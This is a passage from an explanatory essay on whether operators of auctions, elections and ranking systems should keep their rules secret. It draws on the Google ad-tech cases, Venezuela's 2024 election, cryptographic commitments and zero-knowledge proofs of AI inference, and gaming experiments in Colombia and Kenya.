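The conditions also include a reserve price (the lowest the seller will accept) that all the bidders know. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption. The seller's cost of parting with the object is private, so bidders can't work out what the reserve should be. In the paper's example, the object is worth either 1 or 2 to each of two bidders, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0. The seller should tell both bidders that the reserve is 1. If the first bids 5/3, however, the seller can tell the second that the reserve is 2, as if the cost had been higher. The second bidder pays 2 half the time, and otherwise the seller still has the first bid, so the seller receives about 1.83 on average instead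 of 1.67.

Banchio and colleagues prove that no static auction, not even the sealed first-price auction, can then be both credible and as profitable as possible. The ascending auction can still be both. If the seller publicly announced the reserve, the first-price auction would be credible again, although the seller might still collude with one bidder before the announcement.

The idea of a safe departure applies directly to polls, although the trilemma is a theorem about selling things and does not show that every poll faces the same choice. In the poll about the square, nearly any announced result would be consistent with one resident's vote, so an official who prefers B could change the totals and no single resident could tell.

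Akbarpour and Li's definition assumes that participants don't compare what they have seen, and in practice it matters a great deal whether they can. If the winner and the loser in the second-price auction met afterwards, they would discover that nobody had bid 95.

### Google's advertising auctions

When someone opens a web page, software often auctions its advertising space before the page finishes loading. Google runs a large exchange for these auctions, called AdX. It also provides a tool that publishers use to offer their space and another, Google Ads, that advertisers use to bid for it. An advertiser and a publisher may therefore both rely on Google to report what happened in the auction.

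Texas and other American states sued Google in December 2020. Their complaint described a secret programme called Project Bernanke, which began in 2013, when AdX was running second-price auctions. Suppose two Google Ads customers bid $10 and $8 and a customer of a rival tool bids $5. Leaving aside fees, the publisher should receive $8. According to the states, Google withheld the $8 bid from the auction, so the publisher received $5, but still charged the winner $8. It then put the $3 difference into a pool and used the pool to raise its customers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost to customers of rival tools.

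If this account is right, the programme was a nearly perfect safe departure. The advertiser paid $8 and the publisher received $5, and each amount was consistent with a runner-up bid of that size. Only somebody who saw both sides of the sale could have noticed that the amounts differed.

Google accidentally made its reply public in April 2021 by filing a poorly redacted answer with the court. It confirmed that Project Bernanke existed and that it did not disclose the details to publishers. It denied wrongdoing and said the information it used to set bids was comparable to what other buying tools held. A spokesman said the states had misrepresented its business. The court papers also referred to an internal 2013 document forecasting that the project would bring in $230 million that year.

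The dispute is therefore over the harm, not the secrecy. A publisher who lost $3 on one sale might have gained on another where the pool raised the winning bid. Only Google has the records needed to calculate the net effect.

In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges, and had tied the two products together. Google is appealing, according to Digiday's *A running list of publisher lawsuits targeting Google's ad tech practices*. The Department of Justice (2026) announced in September that the court had ordered changes to Google's conduct, including closer integration with rivals' products. The monopoly finding means that publishers had few alternatives to Google, though it doesn't establish that Project Bernanke cheated anyone.

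Several publishers are suing Google for damages, and Digiday reports that they accuse it of manipulating the bidding to underpay them. They also complain of a "last look", which let Google see competitors' bids in ad auctions. OpenX (2025), a rival exchange, makes a similar complaint in its own lawsuit. In October 2026 a judge in New York said he would let juries hear claims that Google's conduct over AdX harmed major publishers, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). Google denies all wrongdoing in a related class action, according to a notice to publishers, Kroll Settlement Administration's *If you used Google's Double-Click for Publishers ad server or Google's AdX* (2026).

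Google's search advertising matches the invented bid of 95 even more closely. A winning advertiser's price depends on the runner-up's score, which combines the runner-up's bid with measures of quality. Silver Arbitration Law's *Google's Search Antitrust Ruling* summarises what emerged in a separate case that a court in Washington decided against Google in August 2024. The firm wants advertisers as clients and paid to publish the article, but the article cites the judgment and the trial exhibits for each point. From 2019 Google multiplied the runner-up's score by an adjustable factor, which raised the winner's price even though no competitor had bid more. Google projected that this would increase the price per click for the top positions by 5% to 6%.

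A Google vice-president testified, "We tend not to tell advertisers about pricing changes", and the court found that many advertisers did not realise Google was responsible for them. Google argued at trial that its advertisements had improved and that price alone was a poor guide to what advertisers got. That may be true, but advertisers could have judged whether the improvement was worth the money if they had known about the changes. Without that knowledge, they would probably have blamed their competitors for the prices they paid.

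Advertisers could not have discovered this by watching their own bills, since prices also rise when more firms bid. The evidence came from a trial in which the government could demand internal documents. Most operators never face such a trial, so it is hard to say how common this conduct is, and a shortage of proven cases is weak evidence that operators are honest.

### Venezuela's 2024 election

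In Venezuela, the aggregation rule was public and simple (the presidential candidate with the most votes wins), but the electoral authority withheld the local results. When voting ends, each machine prints a tally sheet. Officials and party witnesses sign it, and the witnesses are entitled to copies.

On the night of 28 July 2024, with about 80% of the tallies counted, the National Electoral Council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by 51.2% to 44.2%. It did not publish the results from each polling station. The council's president, Elvis Amoroso, blamed an attack against the system that transmitted the data, and the attorney general said the attack had come from North Macedonia. On 22 August the supreme court upheld Maduro's victory, saying its experts had examined the council's records, but it did not publish the records either.

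The opposition had prepared for this. Its witnesses collected tally sheets from more than 80% of the machines, and the opposition posted them online. The sheets showed González with about 67% of the vote and Maduro with about 30%, a lead of roughly four million votes. The missing sheets probably accounted for only about two million votes, so they could not have reversed the result. The government said the sheets were forgeries.

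A United Nations panel of experts examined a sample of them and found that they had the security features of genuine ones. It also said announcing a winner without publishing detailed results had no precedent in contemporary democratic elections. The Carter Center, an American organisation that the council had invited to observe, said it could not verify the official result and that the election could not be considered democratic. The head of its mission later said there was no evidence of a cyberattack.

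The official figures were themselves suspicious. The council's first announcement gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. These are exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total, to the nearest whole vote. With about ten million votes, only around one count in 10,000 falls so close to a multiple of a tenth of a percent. The chance that two candidates' counts would both do so is about one in 100 million. Somebody almost certainly started with the percentages and calculated the votes from them. A careless official might have done this without intending fraud, if given only rounded percentages and asked for totals. But the council would still not have obtained the announced figures by adding up the tally sheets.

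The risk of gaming cannot justify the council's silence, because voting in Venezuela was over and no disclosure could have changed how anyone voted. A ratings site, by contrast, keeps receiving votes, so it can argue that publishing its method would help people cheat in future votes. A cyberattack might explain a delay in transmitting the results, but the council could still have published the paper sheets.

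The local results mattered because people who each knew a small part of the count could have used them to check it. A witness at one polling station could not tell whether a national total of 5,150,092 was right, since almost any total is consistent with one station's sheet. If the council had published a figure for every station, each witness could have checked the one they had signed. The opposition achieved much the same thing by pooling its copies. People who rate films or like posts get no signed copy of the count, and they rarely know who the other voters are.

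## The case for hiding the rule from participants but not from examiners

People who hold the third view accept that publishing an abuse filter helps vote buyers, and that an operator can use a secret filter to hide that it is skewing the results. So they would decide separately, for each part of the rule, who may see it and when. For example, an examiner might see the filter today, and the public might see it once the operator has replaced it.

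### Deciding openly to keep a secret

The political theorist Dennis Thompson defended this idea in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), arguing that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the reasons against it. Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but they may also want policies that would fail if everybody knew the details, such as a tax office's tests for fraud. According to Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Thompson offers two justifications for a secret. One is that a policy needs it, and the other is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the government hides the information but is open about hiding it.

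Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already worked out conditions for this, which Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that the details are secret. Citizens must have a chance to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards.

A ratings site could meet these conditions by announcing that it discounts votes it judges to be coordinated, explaining why it hides its tests for them, and letting outsiders review the tests later. IMDb has done the first two in its replies to film-makers. The Canadian industry department does worse by this standard because it withheld the prompts for its AI consultation without arguing that it needed to, although it did publish the responses.

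Sagar, writing about national security, doubts that the conditions restrain anyone. Explaining why something is secret can give the secret away, so officials offer only vague reasons. Officials also estimate the harm that disclosure would do, which Sagar compares to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. The first problem is milder for a ratings site, because telling people that it has an abuse filter reveals almost nothing, but the second applies in full, because the site's operator estimates the harm of disclosure.

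*Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay by Mokrosinska on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that necessity alone cannot make secrecy legitimate. If officials may hide whatever a serious enough threat requires, each new threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold. The British government used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances" to withhold cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant minutes would, by definition, be the exceptional ones. An operator allowed to hide whatever would help people game the system could stretch that permission in the same way unless someone else checks its judgement.

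Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, offer a more technical answer. They agree that some rules must stay secret, but they also think that people who demand the source code are often asking for the wrong thing. Someone who reads a published program still can't tell whether the operator ran that program on their own case. Kroll and colleagues would have the operator guarantee what they call procedural regularity:

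- The operator applied the same rule to everyone.
- It fixed the rule before it knew whose cases the rule would decide.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each result.
- No interested party controlled any random choice.

An operator can provide evidence of all this without publishing the rule.

### When secrecy does less harm than publication

Secrecy is better than publication when the gaming it prevents exceeds the skewing it adds. Let $G$ be the extra harm from gaming if the operator publishes the rule, $p$ the chance that the operator skews the result, $h$ the harm per month while it does so, and $t$ the number of months until somebody finds out. The expected harm from skewing is $p \times h \times t$, so secrecy is better when

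$$G > p \, h \, (t_{\text{secret}} - t_{\text{public}})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing the rule adds 15 units of harm from gaming, and that there is a 20% chance of skewing by the operator, which does 10 units of harm a month. Critics need 24 months to discover the skewing if the rule is secret and 3 months if it is public. An examiner who can see the secret rule needs 6 months.

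| Arrangement | Extra gaming | Months until discovery | Expected harm from skewing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret from everyone | 0 | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Public | 15 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Secret, with an examiner | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

If the only choice is between telling everyone and telling no one, the operator should publish the rule. Telling an examiner can make secrecy the better choice, because most of the harm from secrecy came from how long the skewing took to discover. Secrecy with an examiner is better than publication if $2t < 21$, where $t$ is the number of months the examiner takes to find the skewing, so the examiner must find it in less than 10.5 months.

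This advantage can disappear if the examiner is unreliable. Suppose the examiner finds the skewing after 6 months with probability $q$ and otherwise misses it for the full 24. The skewing then lasts $24 - 18q$ months on average, which is below 10.5 only if $q$ is above 75%. The advantage also depends heavily on how much gaming publication would cause. If publication would add only 3 units instead of 15, its total falls to 9, and even a perfectly reliable examiner must find the skewing within 4.5 months for secrecy to remain better.

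The formula treats the chance of skewing as fixed, though an operator that expects to be caught will probably skew less. It also assumes that harm builds up month by month, which fits a feed or a ratings site better than a consultation. If parliament passes a law a month after a ministry publishes a slanted summary, an examiner who finds the slant in month six is too late. The examiner should check a summary like this before anyone acts on it.

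### Confidential inspection

The simplest way to hide the rule from participants while letting an examiner check it is to bind the examiner to confidentiality. The operator hands over the rule, the filter, the inputs and the log of changes. The examiner reruns the calculation and compares the result with the published one, then reads internal messages and rejected alternatives to find out why the operator chose this rule. Finally, the examiner publishes a verdict without disclosing the confidential details.

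An examiner can in principle uncover both forms of skewing this way. In the hypothetical poll about a public square, the examiner could phone the 80 supporters of design A whose votes the filter discarded, and check the filter's date in the log.

If only examiners can see the rule, the public has to trust them. Sagar argues that secret oversight moves the danger of abuse without removing it. An oversight committee may cover up for the government if most members belong to its party, or leak whatever embarrasses it if most belong to the opposition. Members can't individually go public with their concerns, because that would defeat the purpose of the committee, and citizens never see enough to know whether their trust is justified. Overseers may also see only what the operator chooses to show them. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned from the news that the president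 had authorised wiretapping without warrants. Inspections of commercial and public algorithms have had varied results in the cases where there is a record.

Examiners can also leak the rule to participants. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells a story in which the poet Goethe wanted to know how much his publisher would pay for a poem. Goethe left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for a bid. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount and Goethe learned nothing. With the invented numbers above, the risk of leaks is less dangerous than keeping the rule from examiners. Even if a leak caused the full 15 units of gaming, secrecy with an examiner would still beat publication unless the chance of a leak was above 60%.

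### Publication after a delay

An operator can also keep the rule secret only while participants could use it to game the result. It announces a publication date in advance and on that date publishes the rule and the inputs, so that critics can recompute the old results. Sagar traces the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that the harm from publicity ends at some point but that the public never stops needing the information.

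Delayed publication suits a process that ends. A ministry could publish the prompts it used to sort consultation responses as soon as the sorting is finished, because nobody can game a closed consultation. The prompts would help a lobby only if the ministry used them again.

Delayed publication is harder to use in a system that runs continuously. If the operator publishes each rule a year after adopting it and critics then need 3 months, skewing lasts 15 months. The expected harm in the invented example is then 30, compared with 21 under immediate publication. To do better than immediate publication, the delay would have to be shorter than seven and a half months, even if gamers could do nothing with an old rule. In practice they could often use one, because an operator that spent years developing a filter is unlikely to replace all of it within a year.

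Sagar's main objection is that nobody can predict when a secret will become harmless, so somebody has to decide, and that person may have something to hide. Officials can also destroy the records before they are disclosed, as they did in the Iran-Contra affair. Fixing the disclosure date in advance removes the discretion to extend the delay. Critics also need proof that the published rule is the one the operator used, because the operator could otherwise publish a tidied-up version.

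### A public rule with a random draw at the end

Some rules can be public from the start if they depend on a random number that nobody knows yet. The operator publishes the rule, collects the inputs and locks them. Somebody draws the number in public only after that, and anyone can then rerun the rule with it.

The draw is most useful for choosing whom to check. Suppose the city announces that after its poll closes, it will pick 100 of the 1,000 voters at random and ask each for proof of address. Even knowing this rule, a firm that bought 80 accounts has only about a 1 in 6,600 chance that none of them will be picked. The city can't single out supporters of A either, unless it controls the draw.

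Drawing the rule itself at random works less well. In the earlier election with nine voters, A wins if a second place is worth less than 2/7 of a point, and B wins if it is worth more. Suppose an official draws that value at random between 0 and 1 after the vote. If everyone is honest, A has a 28.6% chance of winning. One of A's supporters can raise it to 33.3% by falsely ranking B last, with no risk of electing C, whom they like least, because B still wins the rest of the time. If two supporters do it, A's chance drops to 25% and C wins otherwise. The draw reduces the gain from lying and makes lies harder to coordinate, but a voter can still gain by lying, and the result now depends partly on chance.

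An operator that draws a random number alone can keep drawing until it likes the result. Kroll and colleagues note that a computer can try millions of draws in minutes. They recommend generating all the random choices from one short number, called the seed, and building it from several sources. These could include dice rolled at a ceremony, a number from an outside body and digits that participants supply. A suitable procedure makes the seed unpredictable if even one contributor is honest. The operator must also fix the order of the cases beforehand, or it could rearrange them to give its favourites the lucky draws.

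The main example is the American diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspect favouritism, and programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. The old software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. A shared seed would make draws reproducible, but applicants also want privacy, so the department needs a way to prove facts about the list of applicants without publishing it.

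### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The operator combines its secret $m$ with a random number $r$ and publishes the result. One standard method uses two public numbers, $g$ and $h$, in a kind of arithmetic where raising a number to a power is easy but working out which power somebody used is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible:

$$c = g^{m} h^{r}$$

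Publishing $c$ reveals nothing about $m$, because for every possible $m$ there is some $r$ that would give the same $c$. Without $r$, a critic could compute the fingerprint of every plausible weight and find the match. The operator also can't switch to a different secret later, because opening $c$ with two different secrets would require working out which power of $g$ equals $h$, which is infeasible. Somebody other than the operator must therefore choose $h$.

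Suppose a website commits to the weight $a$ of a like and the weight $b$ of a reply, using random numbers $r_a$ and $r_b$. A post gets 30 likes and 5 replies, and the site announces a score of 80, along with the number $R = 30r_a + 5r_b$. Anyone can then check that

$$c_a^{30} \, c_b^{5} = g^{30a + 5b} \, h^{30r_a + 5r_b} = g^{80} h^{R}$$

If the site had used different weights for this post, the score would be wrong and the two ends would not match. The outsider has verified the sum without learning either weight.

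However, outsiders can work out the rule from the results even when the proof does not reveal it. If a second post has 10 likes, 8 replies and a score of 90, an outsider can solve two equations and find that $a = 1$ and $b = 10$. Even if the site published only the order of the posts, an outsider could infer from the second post ranking above the first that a reply is worth more than 6⅔ likes. A spammer who watches thousands of rankings can estimate the ratio much more closely.

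A zero-knowledge proof extends the check to almost any computation and can hide the score as well as the weights. The operator breaks the computation into many small equations and commits to the values in them. A random challenge then tests all the equations together and almost certainly exposes any false step, while random masking hides the values. Kroll and colleagues propose that the operator publish separate commitments to its rule, the inputs and the result, then prove that applying the committed rule to the committed inputs gives the committed result. If a court later orders the operator to open the commitments, the court can confirm that the rule it sees is the one the operator used.

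The US courts have a similar problem with secret surveillance orders. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes auditing these orders by having judges, police and companies publish cryptographic commitments to what they did and prove in zero knowledge that their actions were consistent. The system ran efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* also covers cases where the rules themselves are secret, using a public record that officials can't backdate.

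### Running a rule that nobody else ever sees

Canetti and colleagues prove that an operator can commit to a rule, run it and convince participants that it did so without disclosing the rule to anyone, including an examiner. The operator publishes a commitment to the hidden rule and a proof that the rule has the promised properties. After participants report their preferences, the operator announces the result with a second proof that the hidden rule produced it.

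The scheme must pass two tests, one for hiding the rule and one for committing the operator to it. In the hiding test, an observer sees two runs that used different rules but had the same reports and the same result, and tries to guess which rule belongs to which run. The observer's probability of guessing correctly must be at most $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. In the commitment test, if the operator announces a result that its fixed rule would not have given, the check must fail with a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Both guarantees assume that some well-studied mathematical problems are too hard for anyone's computers to solve.

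Canetti and colleagues mainly want to hide a seller's costs, and their standard example of a promised property is that honesty is each participant's best strategy. An operator usually can't promise that for a vote with three or more candidates, but it could prove that its formula doesn't depend on the names of the products it ranks, or that swapping the votes for A and B would swap their positions.

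Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) use simple commitments to get around Akbarpour and Li's trilemma in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to a bid, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to everyone. The bidders then reveal their bids, which the auctioneer also forwards. If the true bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can no longer invent a bid of 95 after seeing the 100.

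The auctioneer can still plant fake commitments to bids of 75, 85, 95 and 105 in advance. Once it sees the bid of 100, it reveals the first three, conceals the last and charges the winner 95. Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining anyone who commits to a bid and doesn't reveal it, and giving the fine to the winner. A large enough fine makes the trick unprofitable if very high valuations are sufficiently rare. When they are more common, the auctioneer may still gain a little by cheating, and for some distributions no fine is enough. The design does not assume that most bidders are real, which is sensible on the internet, where an auctioneer can create thousands of fake ones.

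The voting system MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), proposed in 2019 by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, keeps the votes secret and makes the rule public. Voters encrypt their votes so that only a coordinator can read them, and post them to a blockchain, a shared public record from which the coordinator can't delete anything. A voter can also send an encrypted message that replaces the key used to sign votes. Someone who has taken a bribe can therefore change keys in secret, then show the briber a vote signed with the old key, which won't count. The coordinator publishes the totals and a zero-knowledge proof that they follow from the messages.

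Under MACI, vote buyers can't tell whether they got the votes they paid for, and the coordinator can't miscount. But the coordinator can read every vote, so a corrupt one could tell a buyer which voters kept the bargain. MACI also needs a separate system to ensure that each person registers only once.

### Buterin's proposal for X

ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for ZK-Proofs in Social Media* (2025) reported that Buterin suggested combining these designs for X in December 2025. X would prove every decision of its ranking algorithm in zero knowledge. Ideally, it would also record timestamped posts, likes and reposts on a blockchain, so that its servers could not suppress them or falsify when they arrived. X would commit to publishing the full code after one or two years.

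Each part covers a gap in the others. The proofs would show that X had followed its algorithm, the blockchain would show that it had used the likes it received, and the delayed code would show whether the algorithm was any good. The proofs could also cover the spam filters that X left out of its August 2026 code release. The delay is the weakest part, because someone whom the algorithm treated unfairly might wait two years to find out. A published record of every like would also help spammers measure the results of their experiments.

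Buterin responded in January 2026 to Elon Musk's promise of monthly code releases. According to Okoth (2026), in *Elon Musk Promises Open Algorithm, But Vitalik Wants Proof Users Can Trust*, Buterin asked for anonymised likes and posts that outsiders could audit after a delay, so that users who suspected X of hiding their posts could trace what had happened. He thought a monthly schedule might be too ambitious for a system that changes so often, and suggested aiming for full transparency within a year.

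### What a proof costs for a large model

Proving that a weighted sum was computed correctly takes little work, but a language model performs billions of calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), which made proofs impractical until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose proof system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

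Costs have since fallen a lot. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 32-billion-parameter model's run on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token, for 6.4 cents in total. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a verifier can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs leak information. About 20,000 of them would reveal a model's secret weights, so Solberg intends Sable for auditors and for models whose weights are already public. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. It handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one processor, in passages of up to 1,024 tokens, and by default it proves only the next token after each passage.

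A model can sort a letter under a heading by outputting a single token. If each response in the Canadian consultation fitted into one passage with its instructions, FlashProve could prove all 64,600 classifications in about a week on a single processor. A ministry could easily afford that. But it would be keeping the prompt secret rather than the model's weights, so it would need a proof that also hides the prompt.

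Few companies would multiply their computing bill by 40 or 50 to prove every decision made by a feed that ranks posts with a large model. The operator could instead commit to all its decisions and then prove a random 1% of them, chosen by a public draw. An operator that cheated on 500 decisions would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, but one that cheated on only 10 would escape about 90% of the time. Sampling therefore protects the overall result much better than it protects an individual user.

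*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method than zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system that took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The newer method commits to a model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small part of them for checking. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights, which is a drawback for an operator who wants to keep the model secret.

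Making the arithmetic exact also changes some of the model's outputs. Ordinary models use rounded arithmetic that can give slightly different answers on different machines, so Solberg replaces it with whole-number arithmetic. The converted model's first choice of token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. An operator would have to use the converted model for its real decisions, because a proof about the converted model doesn't establish what the original did.

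### What a proof cannot establish

A proof shows that the operator followed the rule it committed to. Kroll and colleagues stress that this does not make the rule good policy. The city could prove that it discarded only accounts less than a month old, even if an official chose that cut-off to help B. Committing before the poll opens prevents the official from choosing the cut-off after seeing the votes, but the official may already know that A's campaign started late.

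Proving particular properties helps only if somebody thinks to ask for them. The city could prove that its filter never looks at which design a voter chose, but a filter based on account age would pass that test and still favour B.

A proof also doesn't show that the inputs are real. If the operator gives each voter a receipt linked to the committed list, voters can check that it has not dropped their own votes. Extra votes are harder to detect, because they don't affect any real voter's receipt. Kroll and colleagues raise this problem for the visa lottery, where the department could add fictitious applicants and give any visa they won to somebody it favoured. Proving that it had added none is technically difficult, though researchers have developed methods for doing this in secure elections. Outsiders can also add fake inputs by using bots. If a marketing firm gets a thousand bot accounts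 past the filter, an honest operator will count their likes and its proof will still be valid.

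## Does secrecy stop participants from gaming?

The argument for hiding the rule from participants depends on whether people who don't know a rule distort its results much less than people who do. The best evidence comes from scores that governments and lenders give to individuals, because researchers can compare those scores with people's actual circumstances. Nobody has a similar independent record of what voters wanted.

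### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed poorer households for a national Census of the Poor. A formula turned the answers to about 24 questions on housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 to 100. An urban family that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipal officials organised the interviews and processed the answers. Sometime after July 1997 the government explained the formula to those officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

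*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years, it found no reliable difference between the number of people just below the threshold of 47 and the number just above it. From 1998, far more people scored just below the threshold, and the gap kept growing. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, scored with the same formula, show no such gap, and nobody gained anything by looking poor in those surveys. The recession of 1999 therefore can't explain the gap.

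Much of the evidence points to officials rather than families. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers almost exactly matched those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were recorded after 1997. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. They also had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk, which families could hardly have arranged. Most recorded scores followed from the recorded answers, so the cheats had generally changed the answers and let the software calculate the scores.

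Local politicians had a motive, since they could offer eligibility in return for votes. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump was larger in places where the previous election had been close. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a 0.18-standard-deviation increase in the jump. There was no such link at other times. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget.

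This is good evidence that a known formula makes precise cheating easier. It is much weaker evidence for hiding rules from participants, because the people who exploited the formula worked for the bodies that ran the census, and hiding it from families would not have stopped them. Officials also had the scoring software, so a determined one could presumably have entered invented answers until the score fell below 47.

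At about the same time, people were also learning that they needed a low score, which gave politicians more reason to supply one. Many had at first believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and politicians took advantage by holding more interviews around elections, with a marked peak before the 1997 vote. The release of the formula probably explains much of the jump, but the data can't completely separate its effect from that of this growing awareness.

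The government began a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover list this among the changes that help to reduce manipulation. They also cite later research that documented manipulation by individuals under the new census, so the secret formula did not end it.

### Hidden and disclosed rules in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, directly compared secrecy with disclosure in an experiment. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how each person used the phone. Many Kenyan lenders use such data to score borrowers. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to characteristics the app predicted, such as income or intelligence.

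The researchers first paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, which showed how easily people could manipulate each one. The number of texts sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people called during working hours. Incoming messages and calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones because they require somebody else's help.

The researchers then built two kinds of rule. The standard kind used whatever best predicted the characteristic when people had no reason to fake their behaviour. The robust kind also accounted for how easily people could fake each behaviour. For example, high earners tend to send fewer texts, so the standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because it is easy to stop texting for a week.

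Each week the researchers randomly assigned each participant a target and a rule, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. If the rule was hidden, participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, say, that they were high earners. If it was disclosed, they also got the formula in plain words and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. In one example from the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*), the payment started at 200 shillings, fell by 1 for every 10 texts sent and by 1 more for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and rose by 5 for every 10 calls made.

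The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the targets.

| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The disclosed robust rule was 9.3% worse than the hidden standard one. Secrecy therefore protected accuracy, but the researchers could avoid more than half of the damage from disclosure by using the robust rule.

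The participants' behaviour suggests why. The rule for income rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. When the researchers hid it, people made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than usual. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. These estimates are imprecise on their own, but across all the targets, about 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people knew the rule, compared with 39% when they had to guess.

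However, the experiment's conditions strongly favoured secrecy. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody who had seen the rule for a target later received a hidden challenge for the same target. Participants had little time to work out the rule and, with at most $10 at stake, little reason to try. Outside the experiment, a fraudster spent several months studying one lender's approvals using 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Björkegren and colleagues.

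### When disclosure helps the operator

People who don't know a rule often guess at it from other people's results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens when the guesses are slightly wrong. Let $f$ be the operator's rule and $\hat{f}$ the rule that people think it uses. They define the price of opacity as

$$\text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

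where the first term is the operator's error rate when people adapt to their guess, and the second is its error rate when they adapt to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

A small wrong guess about a secret rule can do a lot of harm. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone whose honest score is at least 60, and knows that applicants will pad their scores by up to 10 points if this gets them a loan, so it sets the bar at 70. If applicants know the bar, qualified ones pad their scores to 70 and unqualified ones can't reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes. But if the bank hides the bar and applicants conclude from their friends' experience that it is 68, nobody pads beyond 68. The bank then rejects every qualified applicant with an honest score between 60 and 69, even though their guess was only 2 points too low.

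The result assumes that the operator designed its rule for people who know it, then hid it. It also assumes that people learn about the rule from a sample of past decisions, and that the operator doesn't know what they have concluded. If it did, it could adjust for their mistakes. Even under these assumptions, as Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge, secrecy can make the operator more accurate, because a wrong guess about the rule can happen to correct one of the operator's errors.

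The equivalent figure in Kenya was negative because the robust rule did better hidden ($3.71) than disclosed ($4.13). Participants there had almost no past decisions to learn from. The bank's problem is more likely to affect a long-established ranking with many observers, such as a search engine whose methods website owners constantly discuss. It would also affect the people being ranked more than the voters, because an honest voter doesn't usually need to adapt. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

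*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, by Wang and colleagues, gives a different reason for an operator to publish its algorithm. In the model, disclosure can push users to invest in features that the firm values more. The firm can therefore gain from disclosure even if its hidden algorithm relies mainly on features that merely correlate with what it wants, and even if users can change those features with almost no effort.

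For instance, an employer's algorithm might favour applicants who play chess and those who have passed a programming course. Once the employer publishes this, everybody claims to play chess and the claim becomes worthless. Applicants can now stand out only by taking the course, which makes them better programmers. The employer has one less way to tell applicants apart, but the applicants are more skilled. They may be worse off, however, because they have to pay for the course.

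This works only if people can respond by improving something real. Participants in Björkegren and colleagues' experiment couldn't, because sending fewer texts doesn't raise anyone's income. The model therefore suits the things being ranked, which their makers can improve, better than it suits the votes, since clicking "like" a hundred times doesn't make a person like the post more.

### Why votes and clicks are easy to fake

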